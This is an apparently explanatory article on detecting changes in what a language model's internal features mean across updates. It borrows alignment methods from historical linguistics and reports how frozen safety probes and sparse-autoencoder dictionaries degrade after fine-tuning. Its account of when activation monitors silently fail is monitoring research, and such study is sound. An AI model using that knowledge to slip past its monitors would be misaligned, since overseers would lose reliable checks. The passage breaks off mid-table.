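# Tracking Changes in the Meaning of a Model's Internal Features Across Updates

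## What it means for a model's feature to change meaning

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers correspond to things a person can recognise, such as a home address, a harmful request or the start of a new step in a calculation. Researchers call these patterns *features*. Developers build monitoring tools on features, but they also keep updating the models, and an update can change what a feature responds to, or what it causes, without any visible sign. Research on detecting these changes is only a few years old. Historical linguists have spent longer on the similar problem of detecting changes in word meaning from large collections of dated text, and both their methods and their mistakes are relevant to research on features.

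### A probe for personal data

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, used two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and up to 1,000 texts, half of them containing personal information. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called *activations*, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Duan recorded the activations at the last token of each text and used them to train a linear *probe*, a small classifier that multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score for how likely the text is to contain personal information.

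Duan then froze the probe and updated the model. Most of the damaging updates were *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Duan used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. After updating the model, Duan ran the test texts through it and scored them again with the frozen probe.

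The scores had become worse at distinguishing texts with personal data from texts without it. Duan measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with personal data scores above a randomly chosen text without it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Before any update, the personal-data probes had a median AUC of 0.85. Across all the updates, the median change was a loss of 0.09, the largest among the four kinds of probe in the study. This loss can't be detected from a probe's output alone, only by testing the probe again on labelled texts.

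Fine-tuning left the model's information about the monitored concept mostly intact. Duan trained fresh probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance. The old probe had lost performance because its weights no longer matched the way the model encoded the information. Personal data may be a partial exception, because two of Duan's seven fine-tuning conditions directly retrained how the model handles such data, and some of the loss there could reflect a real change in what the model represents. Quantisation, which stores the same weights at lower precision, did far less harm than fine-tuning, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirms this contrast with different data.

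A probe's score can also lose its meaning while the probe ranks texts about as well as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a threshold at which a probe for harmful prompts flagged about 1% of benign ones, then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of benign prompts above the threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so a score that had been unusual for a benign prompt became much more common. AUC, which measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

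### Directions, probes and dictionaries

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer adds to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. The activations at any layer are therefore a running total, called the *residual stream*, of the token's initial encoding and everything the layers so far have added. Duan's probes take their input from the residual stream, as do most of the tools researchers use to follow features over time.

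Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts. A feature, in their definition, is a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and also has a causal bearing on its expression. The simplest such structure is a direction. If φ is a direction and h is the activation vector, the product φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present, and the whole vector is roughly a weighted sum of many such directions:

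h ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found features that do not lie along straight lines.

A feature's meaning consists of its triggers, which are the inputs that activate it, and its effects on what the model then writes. Researchers test the effects by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of φ to the activations and observing how the output changes. *Meaning drift* is a change in the triggers or the effects. A change in the feature's coordinates or strength is not meaning drift if the triggers and effects stay the same.

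Individual neurons make poor features because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual remedy is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation vector h as a much longer vector z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from z. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises errors of reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of z is a unit with its own direction, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Researchers name a unit by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Probes and SAEs thus get their names in opposite order. With a probe, somebody chooses a concept, labels examples of it and looks for a matching direction. With an SAE the directions come first, and people work out afterwards what they stand for.

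### How linguists detect that a word has changed

The linguists' methods rest on the *distributional hypothesis*, the idea that a word's meaning shows in the words around it. It goes back to Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth in the 1950s. A *word embedding* applies it by giving each word a vector learned from its contexts, so that words with similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

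Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, tracked how words changed meaning over two centuries. They divided large historical collections, including some 850 billion words of English from Google Books, into decades and trained a separate embedding on each. They used orthogonal Procrustes to align the embeddings in common coordinates, then measured the cosine distance between a word's vectors in earlier and later decades. Early in the twentieth century, *broadcast* was close to words for scattering seed, but from about 1920 it moved towards *transmit* and *radio*. *Gay* started moving away from *happy* and *showy* and towards *homosexual* and *lesbian* around 1950.

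The results were less clean when Hamilton and colleagues went beyond known cases and used the method to find the words that had moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s. They checked the top ten words by hand for each of three kinds of embedding. With the best kind, seven of the ten had really changed meaning, compared with four and one for the other two. *Romance* was on the list from the best kind because some scanned novels had advertisements on their covers. *Male*, on another list, had kept its meaning but had begun to appear in discussions of gender equality. A large distance shows that something about a word's use in the collection changed, but a person still has to find out what. Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* that most studies still concentrate on how much a word has changed,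 and that how it changed is often hard to interpret.

### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Several of the linguists' terms have a fairly direct counterpart inside a model.

| Historical linguistics | Features of a language model |
|---|---|
| A word | A feature |
| A decade of text | A checkpoint: a saved version of the model's weights, during training or after an update |
| Word frequency | Firing frequency: the share of tokens or inputs on which the feature is active |
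| A word with several senses | A feature with several unrelated triggers |
| The word's nearest neighbours | The inputs on which the feature is most active |

The analogy with words breaks down most awkwardly over names. *Broadcast* is spelled the same in 1900 and 1990, so it is obvious which words to compare. An SAE unit has only a number, and separately trained SAEs assign these numbers arbitrarily, as Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* Unit 4,974 in one dictionary is therefore unrelated to unit 4,974 in another. Even two SAEs trained on the same activations of the same model can end up with different units. Barez and colleagues write that a feature found at one checkpoint has "no automatic counterpart" at the next. Probes avoid this problem because the same labelled examples define the concept at each checkpoint. For SAE units,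 researchers have to find the counterpart themselves, and a wrong match looks exactly like a change of meaning.

A second difference from historical linguistics is in what changes and what measures the change. In historical linguistics, the texts change and embeddings are the instrument for studying them. *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations* (2020) shows this most clearly. It uses a single pretrained model, BERT, to produce a vector for every occurrence of a word in every period, and clusters those vectors to represent the word's uses. A comparison of two checkpoints instead keeps the texts fixed and varies the model. The instrument is then a probe or an SAE built to fit the older version, so a poor fit to the newer version can be mistaken for a change in the model's concepts.

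Comparing checkpoints has a large advantage over studying historical changes in word meaning, because researchers can run the same text through both models. A historian cannot have speakers from 1900 and 1990 write the same sentence, each with their own understanding of its words. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, ran the same held-out examples through it before and after, and compared the activations token by token. The average cosine similarity never fell below 0.960. Because the texts are identical, any difference comes from the model, and the kind of artefact that put *romance* on the list cannot arise.

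Chopra's figure also shows how close a fine-tuned model stays to its parent. Word embeddings trained on different decades of text usually lack this closeness. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2018) explains that training typically starts from random numbers and does not fix the orientation of the space, so two runs on the same text produce quite different vectors. Comparing them directly makes no sense until one space has been rotated onto the other. By contrast, a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and inherits most of its coordinates. The nearest historical parallel is the 2014 work of Kim and colleagues, who started each year's embedding from the finished embedding of the year before.

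Raw activations can be misleadingly similar, though. Chopra also passed both sets of activations through an SAE trained on the parent, a *frozen dictionary*, and the similarity of the outputs fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. Chopra takes this as evidence of a rewriting that is not visible in the raw vectors. The SAE's weights did not change, so the difference does come from the model. But each unit in this SAE outputs zero below a threshold, and a slight shift in the activations can push many units across their thresholds at once. A similarity of 0.557 is therefore compatible with extensive meaning drift or hardly any.

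### Four things that can happen to a feature

Any of four events may cause a probe to lose accuracy or a vector to move, and they call for different responses. An engineer can refit the probe if the direction for a concept has shifted, but refitting does little if the model has stopped representing the concept.

A feature may be *re-encoded*, meaning that its direction changes while its triggers and effects stay the same. Duan's retrained probes point to this outcome. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that it also happens during a model's original training. They followed SAE units through the public checkpoints of several small models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the units' directions kept changing after their meanings had stabilized. A change in a feature's vector is therefore weak evidence that its meaning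 has changed. This is an important difference from linguistics, where the distance between a word's vectors is used to measure change in its meaning.

A feature may *change in strength or use* without changing in meaning, just as a word can become more common. Du and colleagues trained one SAE on activations pooled from a small model and its successive checkpoints during reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematics. They defined a unit's drift as its average activation at the last checkpoint minus its average at the start. Only about ten units drifted substantially. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, breaks between reasoning steps and the edges of formulas, while those that weakened included units for the objects and quantities in the problem. Because this method keeps every unit's direction fixed, a feature that had rotated would look like one that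 had faded.

A feature may *change meaning*. Xu and colleagues describe a unit that, at the start of training, responded to the word *firm* in any sense, as in "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". By the end, its strongest activations were all on *firm* meaning a company. Linguists call this narrowing, and Kutuzov and colleagues illustrate it with Old English *mete*, "food", which became *meat*. The evidence for the unit's change is limited because it rests on people's interpretations of a handful of contexts. It also assumes that the unit kept its identity because the researchers started each checkpoint's SAE from the previous one. Moreover, the example comes from training from scratch, when everything is changing, and meaning drift may be much rarer after fine-tuning. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) cites earlier work in which a unit of the same SAE usually still represents similar concepts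 after fine-tuning, and reports that a mathematics fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mainly altered a small subset of units.

Finally, a feature may *disappear*, or a *new* one may arise. This is the hardest outcome to establish. Barez and colleagues warn that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that it rotated, and they advise treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. A model may also have a concept even if the SAE produces no unit for it.

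A change in a unit's meaning often comes with a change in how frequently it fires. For example, a unit that stops responding to *firm* in the sense of "solid" will fire on fewer tokens unless it picks up new triggers.

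## Putting two checkpoints into the same coordinates

Linguists rotate separately trained word embeddings onto one another before comparing them. A fine-tuned model already shares most of its parent's axes, so it is less clear when researchers need to rotate one checkpoint onto another.

### Why separately trained spaces have different axes

*When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective. Most objectives for learning embeddings depend only on the distances or dot products between vectors. Applying any rotation or reflection Q to the whole space leaves such an objective unchanged, because (Qu)·(Qv) = u·v for every pair of vectors u and v. Chance, mainly in the random starting values, determines which of these equivalent versions a training run produces. The vector for *radio* might have a large first coordinate in one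 run and a first coordinate near zero in the next, with the same neighbours in both.

Transformers have a similar freedom because their residual stream has no privileged axes, according to earlier work cited in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026). Rotating the whole stream and absorbing the rotation into the neighbouring weights gives a model that computes the same function. There is therefore no reason to expect two models trained from different random starts to share axes. The axes also shift from layer to layer within one model, so a comparison should pair each layer with the same layer of the other checkpoint and fit a separate map for each pair.

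### Orthogonal Procrustes

The usual remedy is to find the single rotation that brings the first space closest to the second, apply it, and measure the distances that remain. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021) calls this the predominant approach in work on changing word usage. Finding the rotation is known as the *orthogonal Procrustes* problem, and Peter Schönemann published its solution in a psychometrics journal in 1966.

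The method needs *anchors*, which are items that the researcher assumes have not changed. Let X be a matrix whose columns are the anchors' vectors at the first checkpoint, and Y the matrix of their vectors at the second, in the same order. The task is to

minimise ‖QX − Y‖ subject to QᵀQ = I,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the condition QᵀQ = I restricts Q to rotations and reflections. The solution takes four steps:

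1. Multiply the matrices to get M = YXᵀ, which has one row and one column per dimension of the space.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which factors M into UΣVᵀ. U and V are rotations or reflections, and Σ stretches each axis by an amount that is never negative.
3. Drop the stretching and keep Q = UVᵀ.
4. Multiply every vector from the first checkpoint by Q, including those that were not anchors, and compute its cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from its counterpart at the second.

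Dropping Σ works because a rotation doesn't change the lengths of X's columns, so minimising the squared error is the same as maximising the total dot product between the rotated anchors and their targets. That total is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of VᵀQᵀUΣ. The matrix VᵀQᵀU is a rotation or reflection, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. They all equal 1 when Q = UVᵀ, which maximises the trace. The same Q also converts SAE directions and probe weights to the new coordinates, because w·h = (Qw)·(Qh).

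Long vectors influence the fit more than short ones, and an offset shared by all the vectors can dominate it. *OP-IMS @ DIACR-Ita* (2020), an entry in a competition on Italian, therefore scales all vectors to the same length and subtracts their mean before fitting. Subtracting the mean doesn't always matter much. *AETAS* (Wang, 2025), a study of London court records from 1674 to 1913, found almost the same ranking of changed words with and without it.

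Hamilton and colleagues used Procrustes to align the embeddings from each pair of neighbouring decades, with the whole vocabulary as anchors. Their six collections were Google Books in English, French, German and Chinese, the fiction among the English books, and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), which has 410 million words balanced by genre. They tested three kinds of embedding on 28 changes already attested by dictionaries or earlier studies, such as the movement of *broadcast* towards *radio*. Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS, a form of word2vec), which trains a word's vector to predict the words around it, did best on the full English collection. It got the direction of change right in 100% of cases, and 88.9% of the trends were statistically significant. On COHA, which is about two thousand times smaller, those figures fell to 87.5% and 50.0%.

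Hamilton and colleagues' scores are evidence for the embeddings more than for the rotation. In this test they tracked the cosine between *broadcast* and *radio* within each decade, and rotating a space doesn't change the cosine between two vectors in it. The rotation mattered when they searched for unknown changes.

### A worked example with three concepts

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and three concepts, a, b and c. At checkpoint A their directions lie at 0, 90 and 45 degrees. At checkpoint B they lie at 90, 180 and 45 degrees. The apparent drift of each concept, in cosine distance, depends on the anchors:

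| Comparison | Rotation | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fitted on a and b | 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted on a, b and c | 63.4° | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

In the raw comparison, c stays in place while a and b each rotate by 90 degrees. Fitting a rotation to a and b gives 90 degrees, which maps both exactly onto their new positions. The same rotation would take c from 45 to 135 degrees, but c is at 45 degrees in B, so after alignment only c has moved.

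The best single rotation for all three anchors is a compromise. Aligning a and b takes a turn of 90 degrees and aligning c takes none, so the best fit is 63.4 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 2. That is 26.6 degrees too little for a and b, and 63.4 degrees too much for c. If c is the concept that changed, this fit hides almost half of its drift, measured by cosine distance, and makes a and b appear to have drifted when they had not.

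The coordinates alone can't show which row of the table is right. Checkpoint B would look the same whether the axes had turned by 90 degrees and c had changed, or the axes had stayed fixed and both a and b had changed. Using a and b as anchors means assuming the first. That assumption is reasonable for two separately trained embeddings, because their axes are arbitrary and most words keep their meaning, but it may not be for a model and its fine-tuned version.

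*Fake it Till You Make it* (Gruppi, Adalı and Chen, 2021) gives a real example, comparing English texts from 1810–1860 with texts from 1946–2010. Between those periods, *bit* acquired the sense of a binary digit, while *bag* kept its meaning. With the whole shared vocabulary as anchors, the cosine distances were 0.40 for *bit* and 0.41 for *bag*, so the stable word appeared to have moved slightly more. With anchors selected for stability, the distances were 0.61 and 0.01.

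### Choosing the anchors

The error in the fitted rotation depends on how many anchors have changed. If the example had 99 unchanged concepts and one that had turned 90 degrees, the rotation would be off by only about 0.6 degrees. Using every concept as an anchor is therefore fairly safe when few have changed, but it gets riskier as more do.

Results from SemEval-2020, a competition on finding changed words in four languages, fit this pattern. *SChME at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) varied the number of anchors from the 300 most frequent words up to the full shared vocabulary. Accuracy rose with more anchors in German and Swedish, where most of the test words had not changed. In English and Latin, it peaked earlier and then declined. Some of this may be due to the classifier's fixed threshold. If extra anchors reduce all the distances, the classifier will label more words unchanged, which raises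 accuracy wherever most words are unchanged.

One simple alternative is to use only frequent words as anchors. *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) used the 1,000 most frequent, relying on Hamilton and colleagues' finding that frequent words change more slowly. Other methods choose the anchors from the data. *Aligning Vector-spaces with Noisy Supervised Lexicons* (2019) estimates which word pairs don't fit the common rotation and leaves them out. On historical English it excluded 45.5% of all pairs, including *gay*, whose meaning had changed, and *romance*, whose movement was an artefact. Excluding both is right when choosing anchors, because a vector that moved distorts the fit whether or not the word's meaning changed. The share excluded varies widely between datasets. When Gruppi and colleagues ran the same method on British and American English, it kept 24,659 of 26,064 words,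 excluding only about 5%.

Gruppi and colleagues' own method creates artificial changes by moving some word vectors towards others. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the altered words from the current anchors. The words the classifier labels stable become the new anchors, and the cycle repeats.

An option that takes less computation is to keep all the anchors but give less weight to those that fit badly. *Utilizing Language-Image Pretraining for Efficient and Robust Bilingual Word Alignment* (2022), which matches words across languages, fits a first rotation, weights each pair by 1 divided by its remaining error, then fits again and repeats. In the three-concept example, this moves the rotation from 63.4 degrees to 77.7, then 85.1, then 88.2, approaching 90. This works because a and b outnumber c. If most of the anchors had changed in the same way, reweighting would converge on the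 wrong rotation.

Selecting anchors by how little they moved is somewhat circular, because measuring the movement requires a first rotation. Wang took the 1,000 words that had drifted least according to a first fit, fitted again on those alone, and got a similar ranking of the words under study (a rank correlation of 0.83). Because of the circularity, Wang treats this only as a check on the main result. The check is also small, comparing seven words over up to three time spans.

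With language models, the anchors can be activations instead of features. Any token in any text gives a pair of activation vectors, one from each checkpoint, and these pairs can fill the columns of X and Y. A researcher can then use the resulting Q to map feature directions from one checkpoint to the other. This method requires choosing anchor texts instead of anchor words, and the developer can usually guide that choice by knowing what the update was meant to change. After fine-tuning on medical questions, for example, ordinary prose about other subjects is a safer basis for the fit than medical questions.

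The number of anchors matters too. With fewer anchors than dimensions, the fit leaves the rotation undetermined for directions outside the anchors' span. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala across several centuries, used 210 anchor words. In Gemma 3 1B, which has 1,152-dimensional activations, 210 anchors would leave at least 942 dimensions unconstrained. Maystre and colleagues rotated text-embedding models onto one another and found that performance stopped improving at roughly 10,000 paired texts, which is easy to collect for anyone who can run both checkpoints.

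### Methods that avoid a single rotation

Kulkarni, Perozzi and colleagues (2014), in *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change*, fitted a separate linear map for each word. They chose the map that best carried the word's nearest neighbours in the later period back to their positions in the first period, then applied it to the word itself. If the word landed far from its old position, they counted that as change. On Google Books, the method placed the shift in *tape* from adhesive tape to recording tape at about 1970.

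The approach assumes that most words keep their meaning and that local neighbourhoods are therefore preserved. The map is also very flexible. Kulkarni and colleagues used 200-dimensional vectors and did not restrict the map to rotations, so it had 40,000 adjustable numbers and could usually fit a set of fewer than 200 neighbours perfectly. A bigger worry for language models is that related features may change together. If safety training moved a whole family of features for harmful requests, the shared movement would become part of a map fitted on that family, and each feature would appear stable.

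*Temporal Referencing* removes the need for a map by training one space for all periods. In *Time-Out*, Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) pooled the texts from every decade and attached a date to each word under study, so that *computer* became *computer₁₉₂₀*, *computer₁₉₃₀* and so on. When the same word appeared as context for another word, it stayed undated. All the dated versions therefore shared one set of context words, which put them on the same axes. The method instead assumes that the context words keep roughly the same meaning throughout.

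Dubossarsky and colleagues compared the methods on COHA texts from 1920 to 1970. They measured the average cosine distance between decades, then measured it again after shuffling the texts across decades to remove any real trend. They estimated true change by subtracting the shuffled result from the original one. For SGNS, the estimate was 0.033 with Procrustes and 0.059 with Temporal Referencing.

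Part of that gain could come from the pooled training data. To separate the effect of pooling from that of avoiding the rotation, Dubossarsky and colleagues repeated the comparison with an embedding built from word counts, whose axes are the context words themselves, so it needs no rotation. With this embedding, Temporal Referencing raised the estimate only from 0.028 to 0.033. The smaller gain suggests that most of the improvement for SGNS came from avoiding the rotation, although pooling may also help two such dissimilar embeddings to different degrees. In a further test with planted changes, the researchers correctly classified 57% of stable words with Temporal Referencing and 37% with Procrustes, so errors in the rotation evidently make stable words look changed.

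A researcher can put the features of two finished checkpoints into the same coordinates by training one crosscoder on both. A crosscoder is a dictionary of features learned jointly from several checkpoints.

Another way to avoid a rotation is to describe each item by its similarity to a fixed list of *reference items*. If the references are r₁ to rₘ, the description of an item w is the list cos(w, r₁), …, cos(w, rₘ). Rotations don't change cosines, so these lists can be compared directly across spaces. Some monitoring tools for language models use such *relative representations*.

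In the worked example, with a and b as references, c has the description (0.71, 0.71) at checkpoint A and (0.71, −0.71) at B. The cosine distance between these is 1, the same as after the correct rotation. But adding c to the references distorts the distances more than a poor Procrustes fit did. The distance for b, which has not moved relative to a, becomes 0.67, while the distance for c is only 0.5. Gruppi and colleagues note that the Global Anchor method, a well-known version of this approach, is provably equivalent to a Procrustes fit on the whole vocabulary and can suffer from the same distortion. Wang compared the two and found a rank correlation of 0.72. With reference items, the researcher doesn't need to compute a rotation but still has to decide what stayed the same.

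### Rotations between neural networks

Whether a rotation can work at all depends on how similar the two spaces are in shape. Maystre and colleagues proved a bound on this. Suppose each space has D dimensions, and the dot products between items differ from one space to the other by a root-mean-square amount of at most δ. Then some rotation or reflection brings the two sets together with an average squared distance of at most

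√(2D) · δ.

Maystre and colleagues give a case that reaches this bound, so no general bound of this form can be tighter. For vectors of length 1 in 300 dimensions, with δ = 0.01, it guarantees an average cosine distance of no more than about 0.12. In 5,120 dimensions, the width of a large open model, the guarantee weakens to about 0.51, which is of little use. Across 21 pairs of text-embedding models, the distances were well below the bound. However, the bound limits only the average distance, which may change little even if one feature among thousands moves a long way.

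The same paper includes an experiment similar to the frozen-probe problem. Maystre and colleagues trained embeddings of films on six months of ratings, then retrained them for later months. They also trained classifiers to predict a film's genre from the first version and applied them to later ones. Rotating the later versions back onto the first gave better genre predictions than using an unrestricted linear map. On a second task, finding similar films, rotation also did better than starting each new version from the old one's vectors. Starting from the old vectors therefore does not guarantee that two versions remain compatible, at least for small recommendation models trained on new data.

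Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, applied Procrustes to language models of different sizes. They ran 26,074 exam questions through each model in Pythia, an open family with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. Activations have as few as 128 numbers in the smaller models and 5,120 in the largest, so the fitted map places each smaller model's space in a subspace of the largest model's, preserving lengths and angles. They then checked which concepts from the largest model's SAE became active. Fewer than 5% did in models below 200 million parameters, and about 95% did at 410 million.

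The quality of the fit also changes at that size, so the concepts may not actually appear abruptly there. To check the fit, Sawmya and colleagues compared the cosines between questions in each model with those in the largest. The correlation was 0.34 for the smallest model, rose sharply from 410 million parameters and exceeded 0.95 from 2.8 billion. A small model could therefore hold a concept in a differently shaped space, where no rotation would align it with the large model's direction. The correlation shows whether the spaces have a similar shape, but it doesn't test the rotation, because rotations don't change cosines and even a completely wrong one would give the same correlation. Testing the rotation would require measuring the distance between matched vectors on questions left out of the fit.

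### When to rotate, and what to report

Two models trained from different random starts need common coordinates before their directions can be compared, but a fine-tuned model may not need them because its activations can stay very close to its parent's. The lowest average cosine Chopra measured between the two models' activations was 0.960, an angle of about 16 degrees. This was in a late layer, after training on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the drop happened within the first 400 examples, which brought the cosine to 0.971. In an early layer, the cosine was still 0.996 at the end of training.

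If all activations share a large common component, the cosine can stay close to 1 even when the smaller differences between texts, which probes rely on, have rotated. Subtracting the mean before comparing reduces this problem. Duan attributes the failure of the frozen probes to rotated coordinates, and restored the probes with a map fitted on unlabelled activations from both versions.

One measure of drift is not enough. *Raw drift*, the distance before any rotation, is the change that affects a frozen monitor, but a team that reports only this can mistake a rotation of the axes for a new meaning. *Aligned drift*, the distance after rotation, is closer to what a researcher wants to know about the model itself, but it can show no change while the monitor is failing.

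High raw drift with low aligned drift suggests that the coordinates rotated and the feature moved with them. Low raw drift with high aligned drift, as with concept c, is suspicious after fine-tuning, because the feature has stayed where it was in the parent and the rotation has moved it away. The update quite possibly changed the anchors but not the feature, so the natural next step is to refit the rotation on different texts. If both figures are high, a change of axes cannot fully explain the drift, but the feature's triggers and effects still have to be tested before anyone can say that its meaning changed.

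Reporting the rotation itself also helps. For each fit, *Dynamics of Meaning* gives both the error that remains after rotation and the size of the rotation, ‖Q − I‖, which is zero if the axes did not turn. A large rotation would be surprising for a fine-tuned model. It may be real, or there may be too few anchors, which leaves some directions free to rotate without increasing the error.

Some measurements, such as the length of a vector, stay the same when the axes rotate. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) studied concepts relevant to AI alignment and represented each one by the difference between the average activation on examples with the concept and the average on examples without it. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, changed the direction of several of these differences and shortened them. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable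 rewards largely preserved them. Rotated axes could explain the changes in direction but not the shortening, although a general shrinking of all activations could explain that. For all seven pairs of concept and behaviour examined, how far the concept moved also correlated with changes in the models' behaviour, which makes it less likely that only the coordinates changed.

### Maps that hide real change

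A rotation can't stretch the space or change the angle between two features. If fine-tuning weakens one feature or pushes two others closer together, the change will still be there after the fit. A general linear map can stretch the space and change angles, so it can hide these changes. If fine-tuning shrinks the direction for refusing a request to a tenth of its former length, the map can multiply that direction by ten, and the comparison will show no drift. The map can undo any such change unless the direction has been lost completely.

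In Gemma 3 1B, a rotation has 662,976 adjustable numbers and a general linear map has 1,327,104. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map always fits the anchors at least as well as the best rotation, and a smaller error is not a reason to prefer it. Maystre and colleagues compared the two on text retrieval. The rotation usually gave better search results despite its larger error, most clearly when mapping a stronger model's queries into a weaker model's space. The linear map sometimes did better when mapping the other way.

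The remedy for overfitting is to fit the map on some texts and measure drift on others. This doesn't help with the refusal example, because the shrinkage is a real and consistent effect of the training, so the linear map would undo it equally well on new texts. Preventing this requires restricting the map.

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a flexible map to measure change rather than to align checkpoints. It fits the best map of the form Wx + b from a model's activations before safety training to its activations afterwards, then decomposes W − I to find the directions that the training altered most. Using the same map to put the two checkpoints into common coordinates would remove those alterations from the comparison.

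## Following a learned feature from one checkpoint to the next

Once two checkpoints share coordinates, a researcher can measure how far a direction has moved, but must first decide which direction at the later checkpoint to compare it with. Linguists can match a word across time periods by its spelling. For an SAE unit, a researcher can keep using the old dictionary, train a new one and pair up the units, or train a single dictionary on both checkpoints. The choice affects which changes the researcher can detect, and each option tends to produce its own kind of false alarm.

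### Keeping the old dictionary

A frozen dictionary, which Chopra used to compare Gemma 3 1B with its fine-tuned versions, takes the least work. The researcher passes checkpoint B's activations through the SAE trained on checkpoint A:

z = encoder_A(h_B), ĥ_B = decoder_A(z)

Unit 4,974 has the same weights in both runs, so nobody has to look for its counterpart. The same SAE can be used on any number of later checkpoints, and many open models already have a published one.

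The drawback is that the list of features is fixed. If fine-tuning adds a concept along a new direction, no unit represents it. Part of the new signal ends up in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, and the rest activates old units whose weights overlap with the new direction. These units start firing on texts that didn't activate them before, so they appear to have acquired a new meaning.

The dictionary can also stop fitting altogether. The usual measure of fit is the fraction of variance unexplained,

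FVU = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. At 1, the SAE does no better than outputting the average every time.

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, show how bad the fit can get. CLIP is a model that matches images with captions. They trained an SAE on its image representations, fine-tuned the image encoder to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection, and applied the same SAE to the result. They also tried two gentler kinds of fine-tuning:

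| Image encoder | FVU | Original features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.22 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 19% |
| Fine-tuned weights averaged with the original ones | 0.65 | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for moving the representations | 0.23 | 67% |

The measurements don't establish Morelli and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning erased about 80% of the model's concepts. With an FVU of 1.28, the SAE's units no longer describe the activations, so a missing unit could mean that the concept is gone or that the model now encodes it in a way the SAE can't read. Other results in the paper support the second explanation, at least in part. A comparable fine-tuned encoder, using CLIP's original text labels, still classified 63.6% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, down from 68.2%, which would be surprising if 80% of its visual concepts had disappeared.

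The last row of the table is better evidence about features because the dictionary still fits. Even there, a unit can drop to zero without its concept weakening, because the SAE was a *TopK* SAE, which keeps only the k most active units for each input and sets the rest to zero. When one unit becomes more active, it can take another's place among those k.

CLIP's collapse can't be used to estimate what light fine-tuning will do to a language model, but it shows why the fit has to be checked before anyone counts features. This means computing the FVU on the same held-out texts at both checkpoints, separately for each layer. If the FVU has risen, the axes may have turned, so the next step is to rotate B's activations back into A's coordinates (multiplying by Qᵀ, in the notation of the Procrustes method) and recompute the FVU. If it returns to its old level, the dictionary can be used on the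 rotated activations.

Correcting for a rotation would not have fixed the CLIP dictionary. Morelli and colleagues also measured centred kernel alignment, which compares the pattern of similarities among inputs in two models and isn't affected by rotation. It would have been 1 if the axes had only rotated, but it was 0.40.

An average FVU can hide a local failure. If the FVU doubles from 0.20 to 0.40 on the 5% of tokens that concern the subject of the fine-tuning, and all tokens vary about equally, the overall figure rises only from 0.20 to 0.21. It therefore helps to compute the FVU separately for texts that the update was meant to affect. Another useful check is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure how much the next-token prediction loss rises. If it rises much more at B than at A, the dictionary is missing something that B uses.

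### Training a new SAE and matching its units

Training a new SAE on each checkpoint avoids the closed list of features, but it takes far more compute and requires a method for pairing units across the dictionaries.

The standard method is the *Hungarian algorithm*, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. It takes a table of similarities between the units of A and the units of B and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Suppose A has units a and b, B has units x and y, and the similarities are:

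| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
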